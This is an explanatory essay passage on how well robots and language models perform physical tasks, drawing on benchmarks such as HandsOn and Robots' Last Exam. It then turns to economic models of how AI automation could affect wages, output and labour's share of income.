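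This formula works badly when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose a vase stands in front of the cup, and half the operators reached around it ten centimetres to the left while the other half went ten centimetres to the right. The prediction with the smallest average error is straight ahead, into the vase. Newer models, including π0, avoid this by generating one complete, plausible movement instead of an average. Skilled operators also seldom make bad mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. Once the robot drifts into a position that no operator was ever in, the network has little to imitate.

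### How far demonstrations go

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written, but no comparable record of hand movements existed, so robotics companies have to pay people to make one. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. Open X-Embodiment, a research project, has pooled more than a million recordings from many laboratories, covering 22 types of robot. But as Fung explains, skills don't transfer easily from one type of robot to another. A fixed arm can reach across a table without risk of falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to do the same.

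Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *HandsOn*, measured how much robots with many-jointed hands can learn from demonstrations. Operators wearing gloves that recorded the positions of their fingers controlled simulated robots and produced 18,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks. The team trained eight models on them and tested each model 100 times on every task. The best, OpenWAM, which also predicts what the cameras will show next, succeeded 29.1% of the time. Success depended heavily on what the hand had to do:

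| What the hand has to do | Average success of the eight models |
|---|---|
| Push or flick something without grasping it | 51% |
| Move a hinge, drawer, lever or lid | 43% |
| Pick something up, carry it and let go | 35% |
| Work a button, knob, trigger or slider | 14% |
| Pour | 13% |
| Turn an object within one hand or between two | 11% |
| Use a tool on something else | 2.9% |
| Fit or stack parts precisely | 2.2% |

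Many failures happened after the robot had touched the right object. In one task, the robot had to move a computer mouse onto its pad and then click. In 67 of 100 attempts, π0.5, a newer model from Physical Intelligence, clicked before the mouse was in place, because closing the fingers around the mouse also pressed the button. OpenWAM made this mistake 16 times.

More demonstrations help with a single task. When Luo and colleagues trained π0.5 to put a ball in a bowl, its success rate rose from 7% with ten demonstrations to 83% with 438. With scissors, it rose from 1% to 44%. Both rates were still rising at the end, as the last doubling of the data added 18 points for the ball and 26 for the scissors. But a lack of demonstrations doesn't explain why some skills are so much harder than others. Precise fitting tasks had slightly more demonstrations each (a median of 413) than pick-up-and-carry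 tasks (392), yet the models succeeded at the fitting tasks about one sixteenth as often.

Learning 50 tasks also gave the models almost no ability to do new ones. Luo and colleagues tested the models on 16 tasks without giving them demonstrations, including folding a towel and combining skills the models had already practised. No trained model succeeded in more than 0.9% of its attempts. Some models barely used the instructions. When the team changed which ball the instruction named, two models still headed for the original ball in 57% and 71% of the cases examined.

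These results come from a simulation. Luo and colleagues also show videos of real robots running the trained models, but they report no success rate for the robots.

### Language models at the controls

If small robot models can't handle new tasks, a large general model might, because it knows far more about the world. Before the latest models came out, Anthropic researchers tested this idea in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) by letting language models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time when it controlled the arm directly. MolmoAct, a model made for robots, scores 86% on the same family of tasks, according to Understanding Robots.

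Models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, which controls the robot, instead of moving the arm themselves. But the two together usually did worse than the robot model alone, because the supervisor sometimes overrode good decisions. The strongest supervisors helped only with tasks that the robot model couldn't do alone.

Language models are also slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, while a language model can give one only every few seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. They therefore paused the simulation while the models generated the next command, which would be impossible with a real robot.

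OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, was a large step forward. Robocurve, an independent group that tests robots, told Understanding Robots that success at putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. But its lead came from tasks that need knowledge more than dexterity, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled on the precise tasks, and the best specialised models beat it there. As with general AI rankings, a slightly different mix of tasks could have put another model first.

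Luo and colleagues also had Astra control their simulated hands, without any training on the demonstrations, and it succeeded in only 26 of 500 attempts at the 50 main tasks. The hands probably explain part of the difference from Robocurve's result. A simple gripper only opens and closes, whereas here Astra had to set 20 finger joints on each hand, without touch sensors or a ready-made command for grasping. About 40% of its attempts also ended because it reached its command limit. On the 16 tasks that were new to every model, Astra succeeded in 3 of 160 attempts, or 1.9%. That is no worse than the trained models, but far too low to be useful.

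Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported on a test of nine language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. A month earlier, the company had previewed a test with physical robot arms in its own lab. The simulated robot was a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice sessions and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

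OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Forty of those successes came from four tasks it completed every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, and walking across a warehouse without moving any packages. On the other six tasks it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, or 35%. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher they got only five dishes into the rack.

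Grasping was the main weakness. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In an extra trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile. Still, the models are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 on the benchmark, which gives partial credit, while the original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months older, scored 46.

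Another test from the same week separates planning a job from carrying it out with a body. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, which simulates complete jobs in cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. When they controlled a simulated robot with a body and two arms, none of the nine models completed any. A system that failed all 16 jobs could still have a true success rate of up to about 17%, so the result doesn't rule out occasional success. Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 single tasks when testers had set up the starting position, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in completing a long chain of steps.

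### What better control software can do

The software that connects a model to a robot can matter as much as the model, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The Decoder describes an experiment in which language models wrote programs to control a robot. They did well with ready-made functions but succeeded far less often when they had to build the same functions from basic steps such as measuring depth and planning a grasp.

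Robocurve found a large effect on real robot arms. Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it had to wait for another response from the model after each command. The new controls, which Robocurve developed with OpenAI's Codex programming tool, let Astra send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed. Laurente-Ticong gives the results:

| | Original controls | New controls |
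|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the controls made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about 3% of such experiments, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Counting failed attempts, each success cost about $329 with the original controls and about $13 with the new ones.

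That is a large saving for a change of software, but the robot is still far too expensive for ordinary work. Each attempt at standing three bottles upright takes four minutes and costs $12.72, or about $190 an hour, in AI fees alone. A person could do it in a few seconds. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a test by the data company Toloka, found a lower price of about $5 an attempt for picking out objects. Astra succeeded 90% of the time in that test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. If AI is to supply everything people demand, these costs are as great an obstacle as the failures.

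### Robots trained for particular jobs

Companies that build robots for sale mostly use specialised models, and their results are better. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Understanding AI reports that its robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and does no damage, the robot needs about two attempts per success, so each success takes about eight to twenty times as long as it would take a person. A failed attempt at some tasks, such as peeling an orange, can also ruin the materials.

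In January 2026, Holson published a harder list, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of nobody who had announced a solution to any of them.

Rivière and Denain's survey, from February 2026, shows how much the results depend on the task:

| Task | Best evidence at the time | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, at close to human speed | In commercial use |
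| Sorting packages on a conveyor | About 95% accurate for an hour, four times slower than a person | Works in the lab |
| Folding basic laundry | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans | Works in the lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Separate robots have done parts of the job | Severe limits, even in the lab |
| Cooking simple meals | Robots have made a sandwich or grilled meat, but no robot can learn new recipes | Early research |
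| Assembling IKEA furniture | A robot held planks while a person put in the screws | Early research |

Robots do best where people can keep the surroundings and the objects uniform. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required standard. In a factory, too, engineers can make parts arrive in the same position every time. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in 2025 that during an 11-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or roughly 72 an hour. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

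A robot that succeeds in one factory or warehouse can't necessarily move to the next job. Understanding AI describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that took boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse. It needed about 40 seconds per item, and Galbot had to retrain it for each new product. Conventional automation already exists for many jobs that justify this much preparation. To supply everything people demand, AI would also need robots that do well at jobs where so much preparation isn't worthwhile.

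Rivière and Denain think that speed matters less than reliability and the ability to adapt, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But a robot working those hours matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most 2.5 times slower, and Rivière and Denain put most robots at three to ten times slower. Most would therefore do between two and seven hours' worth of human work a day. This may not matter in a home, where chores such as folding towels are rarely urgent.

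Figure has published the most encouraging result on adapting to new places. Gulf News reports that the company's Helix 2.5 model controlled a humanoid robot in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes from which it had no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. It completed 56% of the tasks after the model learned from a large collection of data on human behaviour, while a similar model without that preparation completed 9%. These are the company's own figures, and no independent group has repeated the test. Even if they are right, a household robot that leaves nearly half its tasks unfinished isn't ready for sale. But by these figures, Helix 2.5 coped far better with new situations than the trained models in the simulation by Luo and colleagues, perhaps partly because the tasks in the homes were familiar.

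### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks much of the industry is collecting the wrong data. Several companies hope to train humanoids largely on videos of people doing chores. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objects that a video records where the hands go but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people depend on them constantly. In one experiment he describes, a woman took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took about four times as long.

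In response to people who cite the success of language models, Brooks also argues that large neural networks succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had spent decades learning how to record the right signals and convert them into a form a network can use. Nobody has done this for touch, so collecting more video would only add more of the wrong data.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the title of his essay. The woman eventually lit the match, so touch made her quicker and surer but wasn't essential. But she had a lifetime of experience with working fingertips, which a robot trained only on video lacks.

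Teleoperation provides a better reply to Brooks. The operators in *HandsOn* completed all 50 main tasks by watching a screen and moving simulated hands, apparently without feeling the objects. The images therefore contained enough information for a person to do the tasks, yet the best trained model succeeded only 29.1% of the time. A lack of touch while acting can't fully explain the model's failures on these tasks. Brooks could answer that the operators knew from experience what the objects would feel like. The disagreement would then be about whether a machine must have felt things to gain that knowledge, or can get it from enough images and movements.

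Figure's result is evidence for the second view, because data on human behaviour raised success from 9% to 56%. But towels, toys and bedding tolerate clumsy handling. The results that fit Brooks's view come from tasks in which small forces matter. The models Luo and colleagues trained almost never fitted parts together precisely, despite plenty of demonstrations. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots that handle fragile goods commercially, has force sensors that Amazon describes as a sense of touch.

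Other researchers expect general models to overcome the problem as they grow. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot, as they already use digital tools. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run inside a robot, so the robot would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Faster chips and better control software could reduce the delay, but they would not supply the missing information about how hard a hand is pressing.

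Brooks's argument concerns how robots can learn and doesn't rule out dexterous machines. If he is right, companies will have to build good touch sensors, fit them to both people and robots, and collect new data almost from scratch. The capability reading could still come true for physical work, but it would take longer, perhaps many years longer.

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by training two copies of the same robot on the same demonstrations, with touch sensors switched on for only one, then repeating the training with ten and a hundred times as much data. If the robot without touch catches up on tasks such as threading a needle or fitting a plug into a socket, more data is enough. If its success rate levels off while the other robot's keeps rising, Brooks is right. Researchers could also have people attempt the same tasks guided only by the robot's cameras. If people can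 do a task this way, the pictures contain enough information for someone who already knows how things feel.

Whether robots are ready for ordinary homes is a separate question that needs a test run independently of their makers. The testers could choose the homes, give each robot a full basket of dirty laundry, and count how many clean, folded items end up in the right drawers and how often a person has to step in. If a robot without touch sensors did this reliably, it would be strong evidence against Brooks's view, particularly if some shirts had small buttons to undo.

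## If machines could do almost every task, what would people still be paid for?

If a robot can load sheet metal but can't fit parts together, people still have to do the fitting. As long as some necessary tasks need a person, cheap machines can make that person's time more valuable. Once machines can do every task, nobody can earn much more than a machine would cost to do the same work. Economists' disagreements about AI and pay are mostly about how long people will stay necessary and how much machine work will cost after that.

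### When machines do only part of the work

Economists who study automation usually treat output as a combination of tasks. Take a software company whose output depends equally on writing code and on everything else a product needs, such as deciding what to build and testing it. If c is the amount of coding and e the amount of everything else, both measured relative to today, output is

Y = (½c^((σ−1)/σ) + ½e^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

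Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution production function because σ stays the same however much of each task the company does. If σ is above 1, enough code could make up for having no testing. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however much code the company writes.

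When σ is ½, the exponents become −1 and the formula turns into the harmonic mean:

Y = 2 / (1/c + 1/e).

Today c and e are both 1, so output is 1. If AI raises coding a thousandfold and nothing else changes, output rises to 2 / (0.001 + 1), or 1.998. Infinite coding would raise it only to 2. Tripling both c and e would raise it more, to 3.

The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back output in this way "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for a bad seal.

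Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model to study AI in 2019. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on it and derive a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of today's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| What machines do without limit | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
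|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of everything | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and estimate that people can do half of all paid labour at a computer. With that σ, unlimited free software would add about 1% to American output, and machines that did all the work people can do at a computer would add about 19%. Conversable Economist reports the same 19% from another essay by Jones, but for machines that replace half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is about 0.2.

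These estimated gains are probably too low even if σ is right, because the formula holds the amount of all other work fixed. If machines took over office work, many office workers would move into nursing or construction, and output there would rise too.

Weak links seem to limit software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. With σ at ½, the model would produce this result if coding made up 36% of the cost of a release and the amount of other work stayed the same. But developers may also be using AI to write code they never meant to release, in which case the gap would be little evidence of weak links.

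### How weak are the links?

In the table, the gain from automating half of all paid labour ranges from 19% to about 240%, depending on σ. Nobody can measure σ directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital such as machines. Those studies mostly find an elasticity of substitution between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than this elasticity, because firms in those studies could also respond by automating more tasks.

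Their other evidence is the history of computers. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, yet information technology's share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that a computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

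But an AI system might be able to make that decision, which would remove a weak link instead of strengthening one that was already strong. Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that automating new tasks matters a great deal. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have disappeared, even if machines had improved just as much. The estimate is shaky, because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in which years. If they halve the measured rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

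Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving as they have in American private business, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, economic growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income can't describe a real economy, but it shows that nothing in the model slows growth down.)

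Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks views about weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and, mainly for that reason, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

Another reason for doubt is that Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks. They treat a new invention as a better way to do something people have always done, as a tractor is a better way to till soil. But people also change what they buy. If haircuts became very expensive, many people would grow their hair and spend the money on something machines make. The more readily customers switch like this, the higher the elasticity for the whole economy, even if software can't do any of a barber's work.

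### Pay can rise before it falls

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. In slides for his essay, Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating 75% of their tasks can raise their pay. Uber drivers are in a worse position because a self-driving car does their whole job.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied the point at which rising pay turns into falling pay in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model people can do every task, machines can do some of them, and the machines' share grows. A simple example shows what happens to wages. Suppose all tasks are equally important, σ is ½, and the machines can together do nine times as much work as the people. If machines are able to do a share b of the tasks, output is

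Y = 1 / (b²/9 + (1 − b)²)

until b reaches 90%, and stays the same after that.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 75% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first people gain, because they can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do while machines supply plenty of everything else. The wage peaks at about 4.3 when machines can do roughly 70% of the tasks. After that, machines spread more thinly over more tasks, while people crowd into the few that are left. By 90%, the wage has collapsed, and an hour of a person's work is worth no more than the same amount of machine work, even though a tenth of all tasks still need people.

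The wage also depends on how many machines there are. If machines could do 99 times as much work as people, the wage would be 30 instead of 1 when they could do 90% of the tasks, and would fall back to 1 only when they could do 99%. With unlimited machines, the wage would be 100 when they could do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 when they could do 99%. But automating the remaining tasks would remove the gain and return the wage to 1.

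### When computing power can replace any worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long run if machines can eventually do every task. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replicate any piece of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. If it takes 10 units of computing power to replicate an hour of nursing, a hospital can get that hour from a nurse or from 10 units. For physical work, a unit also includes the energy the machines need. Restrepo accepts that a therapist's human touch may be hard to replicate, but he thinks enough computing power would make up for it. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked that touch.

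He then divides all work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand or become infinitely valuable for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay the same size forever while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

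Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose computers did all the science and people grew all the food. Science would expand with computing power, but the number of people would limit food production, and the economy would stall. It would then be worth moving some computing power into farming. People might keep farming, but computers would do a growing share of it.

From then on, a worker adds to output in the same way as extra computing power does. Leaving supplementary work aside, output is

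Y = A × (Q + E),

where Q is the total amount of computing power, E is the amount it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the value of what one unit produces. Each person does whatever work would take the most computing power to replicate, and earns the value of the computing power they save. If a unit is worth $5 an hour and replacing a nurse takes 10 units, the nurse earns $50 an hour. With 100 such nurses, E is 1,000, and their share of income shrinks as computing power grows:

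| Computing power (Q) | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $10,000 | $50 | 50% |
| 9,000 units | $50,000 | $50 | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $500,000 | $50 | 1% |
| 999,000 units | $5,000,000 | $50 | 0.1% |

The nurses don't get poorer, but nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo suggests governments could redistribute the gains through a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share the returns.

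People can keep doing supplementary work, but the wage ceiling still applies to it. If replacing a waiter takes $50 of computing power an hour, restaurants won't automate the job while they pay waiters $30, but they would if the wage rose above $50. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated, but he writes only that much of it "may never be automated".

So even if AI were capable of producing anything people demand, people would still supply some of what others buy, because the machines would be used for something more valuable.

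Perhaps Restrepo's most surprising result is that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He imagines a zone where a small but representative group of workers carries on exactly as before. They would produce as much as they used to, so if wages outside fell below the old level, total output would rise if they moved in. In a competitive economy that can't happen, since businesses would already have made any change that raised output. The argument says nothing about any one occupation, and it fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. His other results also depend on strong assumptions:

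| Result | Assumptions behind it | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Computers take on all bottleneck work | They can do every task at a finite cost, and computing power grows without limit | People keep control of a bottleneck, and their pay can keep rising |
| Output grows as fast as computing power | Doubling all work doubles output, and nothing else is scarce | A shortage of land or energy slows growth |
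| Wages can't exceed the cost of replacement | Employers can switch freely between people and computers | Licensing laws keep some wages higher |
| Labour's share tends to zero | Computing power outgrows the number of people and their skills | The share settles above zero |
| Workers as a group don't lose | Markets are competitive, and labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs | Machines bid up the price of land and energy, and workers can lose |

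In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which lets economists discuss its effects rigorously. But his model describes where the economy ends up, and the transition may be disruptive. If computing power is plentiful and companies are only waiting for better algorithms, they replace workers as soon as a program can do the job. Pay in an occupation then drops suddenly when its last task is automated. If computing power is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout the transition.

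### Comparative advantage

In his 2024 Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could still be hired even if machines were better than them at everything. His reason is comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least other output to make a given thing.

Suppose one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer. If it is used for medicine, the economy loses $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. So the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

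Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a similar argument that even a being as far above us as we are above ants might trade with us, because its time would have other uses. This may be true, but it doesn't establish how much people would be paid.

The problem with pay is clearer in a different example, where a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. Cooking a meal takes the machine as long as writing five reports, but it takes the person only as long as writing one, so the person should cook. Each hour the person cooks frees three minutes of the machine's time, enough for it to write five more reports.

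But if a machine-hour costs $10, the machine can cook a meal for 50 cents, so nobody will pay the cook more than 50 cents an hour. Writing reports would pay at most 10 cents an hour. A person can use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise finds no economic law that ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

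Smith answers that AI would not stay so cheap. As AI makes society richer, people want more of what AI produces, so its time becomes more valuable. If reports sold for $10 each, an hour of the machine's time would be worth $1,000, and the cook's maximum wage would rise to $50. The next table shows what this would mean for a cook who has to pay $500 in rent.

| Price of a machine-hour | Highest wage for an hour of cooking | Reports that wage buys | Hours of cooking to pay the rent |
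|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.05 | 5 | 10,000 |
| $10 | $0.50 | 5 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | $50 | 5 | 10 |

In every row, the cook's wage buys the same amount of what the machines make. A wage of 50 cents buys five reports at 10 cents each, or one meal, just as a wage of $50 does at the higher prices. The price of machine time matters when people need things that machines can't make more cheaply, such as a place to live. Lower wages wouldn't be a problem if rents fell with them, but cheaper machines don't make land cheaper to produce.

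Smith's doctor example also assumes that five human appointments are as good as one with the AI, which doesn't fit medicine well. A patient can't make up for a poor diagnosis by getting four more. If an appointment with the AI cost $700, the patient would gain $300, more than the $200 they would gain from a human doctor who worked for nothing. The human doctor could charge something only if the AI cost more than $800. Comparative advantage may not even guarantee a positive wage when more of a worse service can't replace a better one.

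### Machines multiply, but land doesn't

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations far from those it was made for. One assumption in the classic examples is that the more productive party can't be copied. In Smith's example, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary because there is only one of him. A company that owns a good AI system can run another copy if it has enough chips.

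This weakens the scarcity defence, because computing power can keep wages high only while something prevents people from building more of it. Suppose a machine-hour rents for $1,000 but costs only $10 to provide, counting energy and a share of the machine's price. Investors would build more machines until the rent fell to about $10, and the highest wage for cooking would fall back to 50 cents.

Smith thinks the supply of computing power might stay limited, and he cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also argues that no amount of computing power would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because AI's opportunity cost keeps rising "without limit" as AI produces more value. Restrepo's model contradicts the claim about opportunity cost. When computing power is the constraint, the value of an extra unit falls as the supply grows, then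 levels off. By that stage computers contribute to every bottleneck task, so doubling computing power doubles output but leaves the value of each unit unchanged.

Smith concedes that competition for shared resources is a bigger threat. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Similarly, people and data centres both need energy. In the introduction to his repost, Smith stresses that he argued only that well-paid jobs were possible. He writes that they depend on limits that apply to AI and not to people, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

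Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes the more pessimistic possibility seriously. His article for Epoch AI defines AGI as a technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, and argues that it may break the historical pattern in which automation created at least as many opportunities as it destroyed. A standard formula shows how wages could fall while the economy boomed. Suppose output depends on the total amount of work, N, done by people and machines, and on a fixed amount of land, T:

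Y = N^(2/3) × T^(1/3).

In a competitive market, two thirds of income goes to whoever does the work and one third to landowners. If machines raise the total amount of work a thousandfold, output rises a hundredfold, because 1,000^(2/3) is 100. But pay for each unit of work falls by 90%, because a hundred times the income is spread over a thousand times the work. Landowners still receive one third of all income, so their income rises a hundredfold.

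Restrepo points out that even in such cases, the combined income from wages and land would rise. In the example, it rises from 1 to about 33, not counting income from the machines. A farm owner would benefit from this, but a tenant would not. Over time, better technology could offset the fall in wages by making land more productive. Summarizing Korinek and Suh's paper, Smith says that scarce land and energy could push wages down, while innovation driven by AI could push them up.

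### The last few tasks

The long-run forecasts differ most over whether machines will ever be able to do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income eventually rises to 100% if they can, but falls to zero if 3% of tasks always need people. Machines become so productive at the other 97% that their output costs almost nothing, so nearly all spending goes to the people who do the rest. This result depends on σ being below 1. If customers could easily do without those last tasks, they would spend most of their money elsewhere.

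Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. People would keep rewiring mainly because robots lack the skill, so better robots could take it over. Laws could reserve other jobs for people, such as judging criminal cases, and some customers may prefer a person. Restrepo would probably reply that this preference is worth only so much to customers, and that enough computing power could outweigh it.

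Economists also disagree about how quickly machine work will get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If replacing an office worker cost $50 an hour today and that cost fell equally fast, it would be under $4 in a year and about 30 cents in two. But the 13-fold figure comes from benchmarks, and an employer would also have to pay somebody to check the work. For many physical jobs, using a machine still costs far more than people earn, as the AI fees for standing three bottles upright showed.

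Forecasts for the next few years differ much less than the theories do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

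Growth figures may not show for a long time which theory is right. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at their historical pace, the economy looks almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not people will always be needed for some tasks. Wages could also mislead us. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn four times their original wage when machines can do 75% of the tasks, but only their original wage when machines can do 90%. So although the radiologists' rising pay shows that they are still needed, we can't infer from it that they will be needed in ten years.

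## Could people's wants ever be fully met?

Most economic models of AI assume that somebody will buy whatever machines and people produce. Under the saturation reading, output grows until nobody wants any more. The British economist John Maynard Keynes considered that possibility in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because meeting them lifts us above others. He thought rich countries might satisfy absolute needs within a century, but that relative needs might be insatiable, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer.

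He also forecast that by 2030 living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that people would work perhaps fifteen hours a week. The first forecast was good. Income per person in Britain and the United States is now roughly four to six times its 1930 level after inflation. The second was badly wrong, since full-time workers in Britain put in about 47 hours a week then and still put in about 37. (Working lives have shrunk by more than this suggests, because people start work later, take longer holidays and live longer after they retire.)

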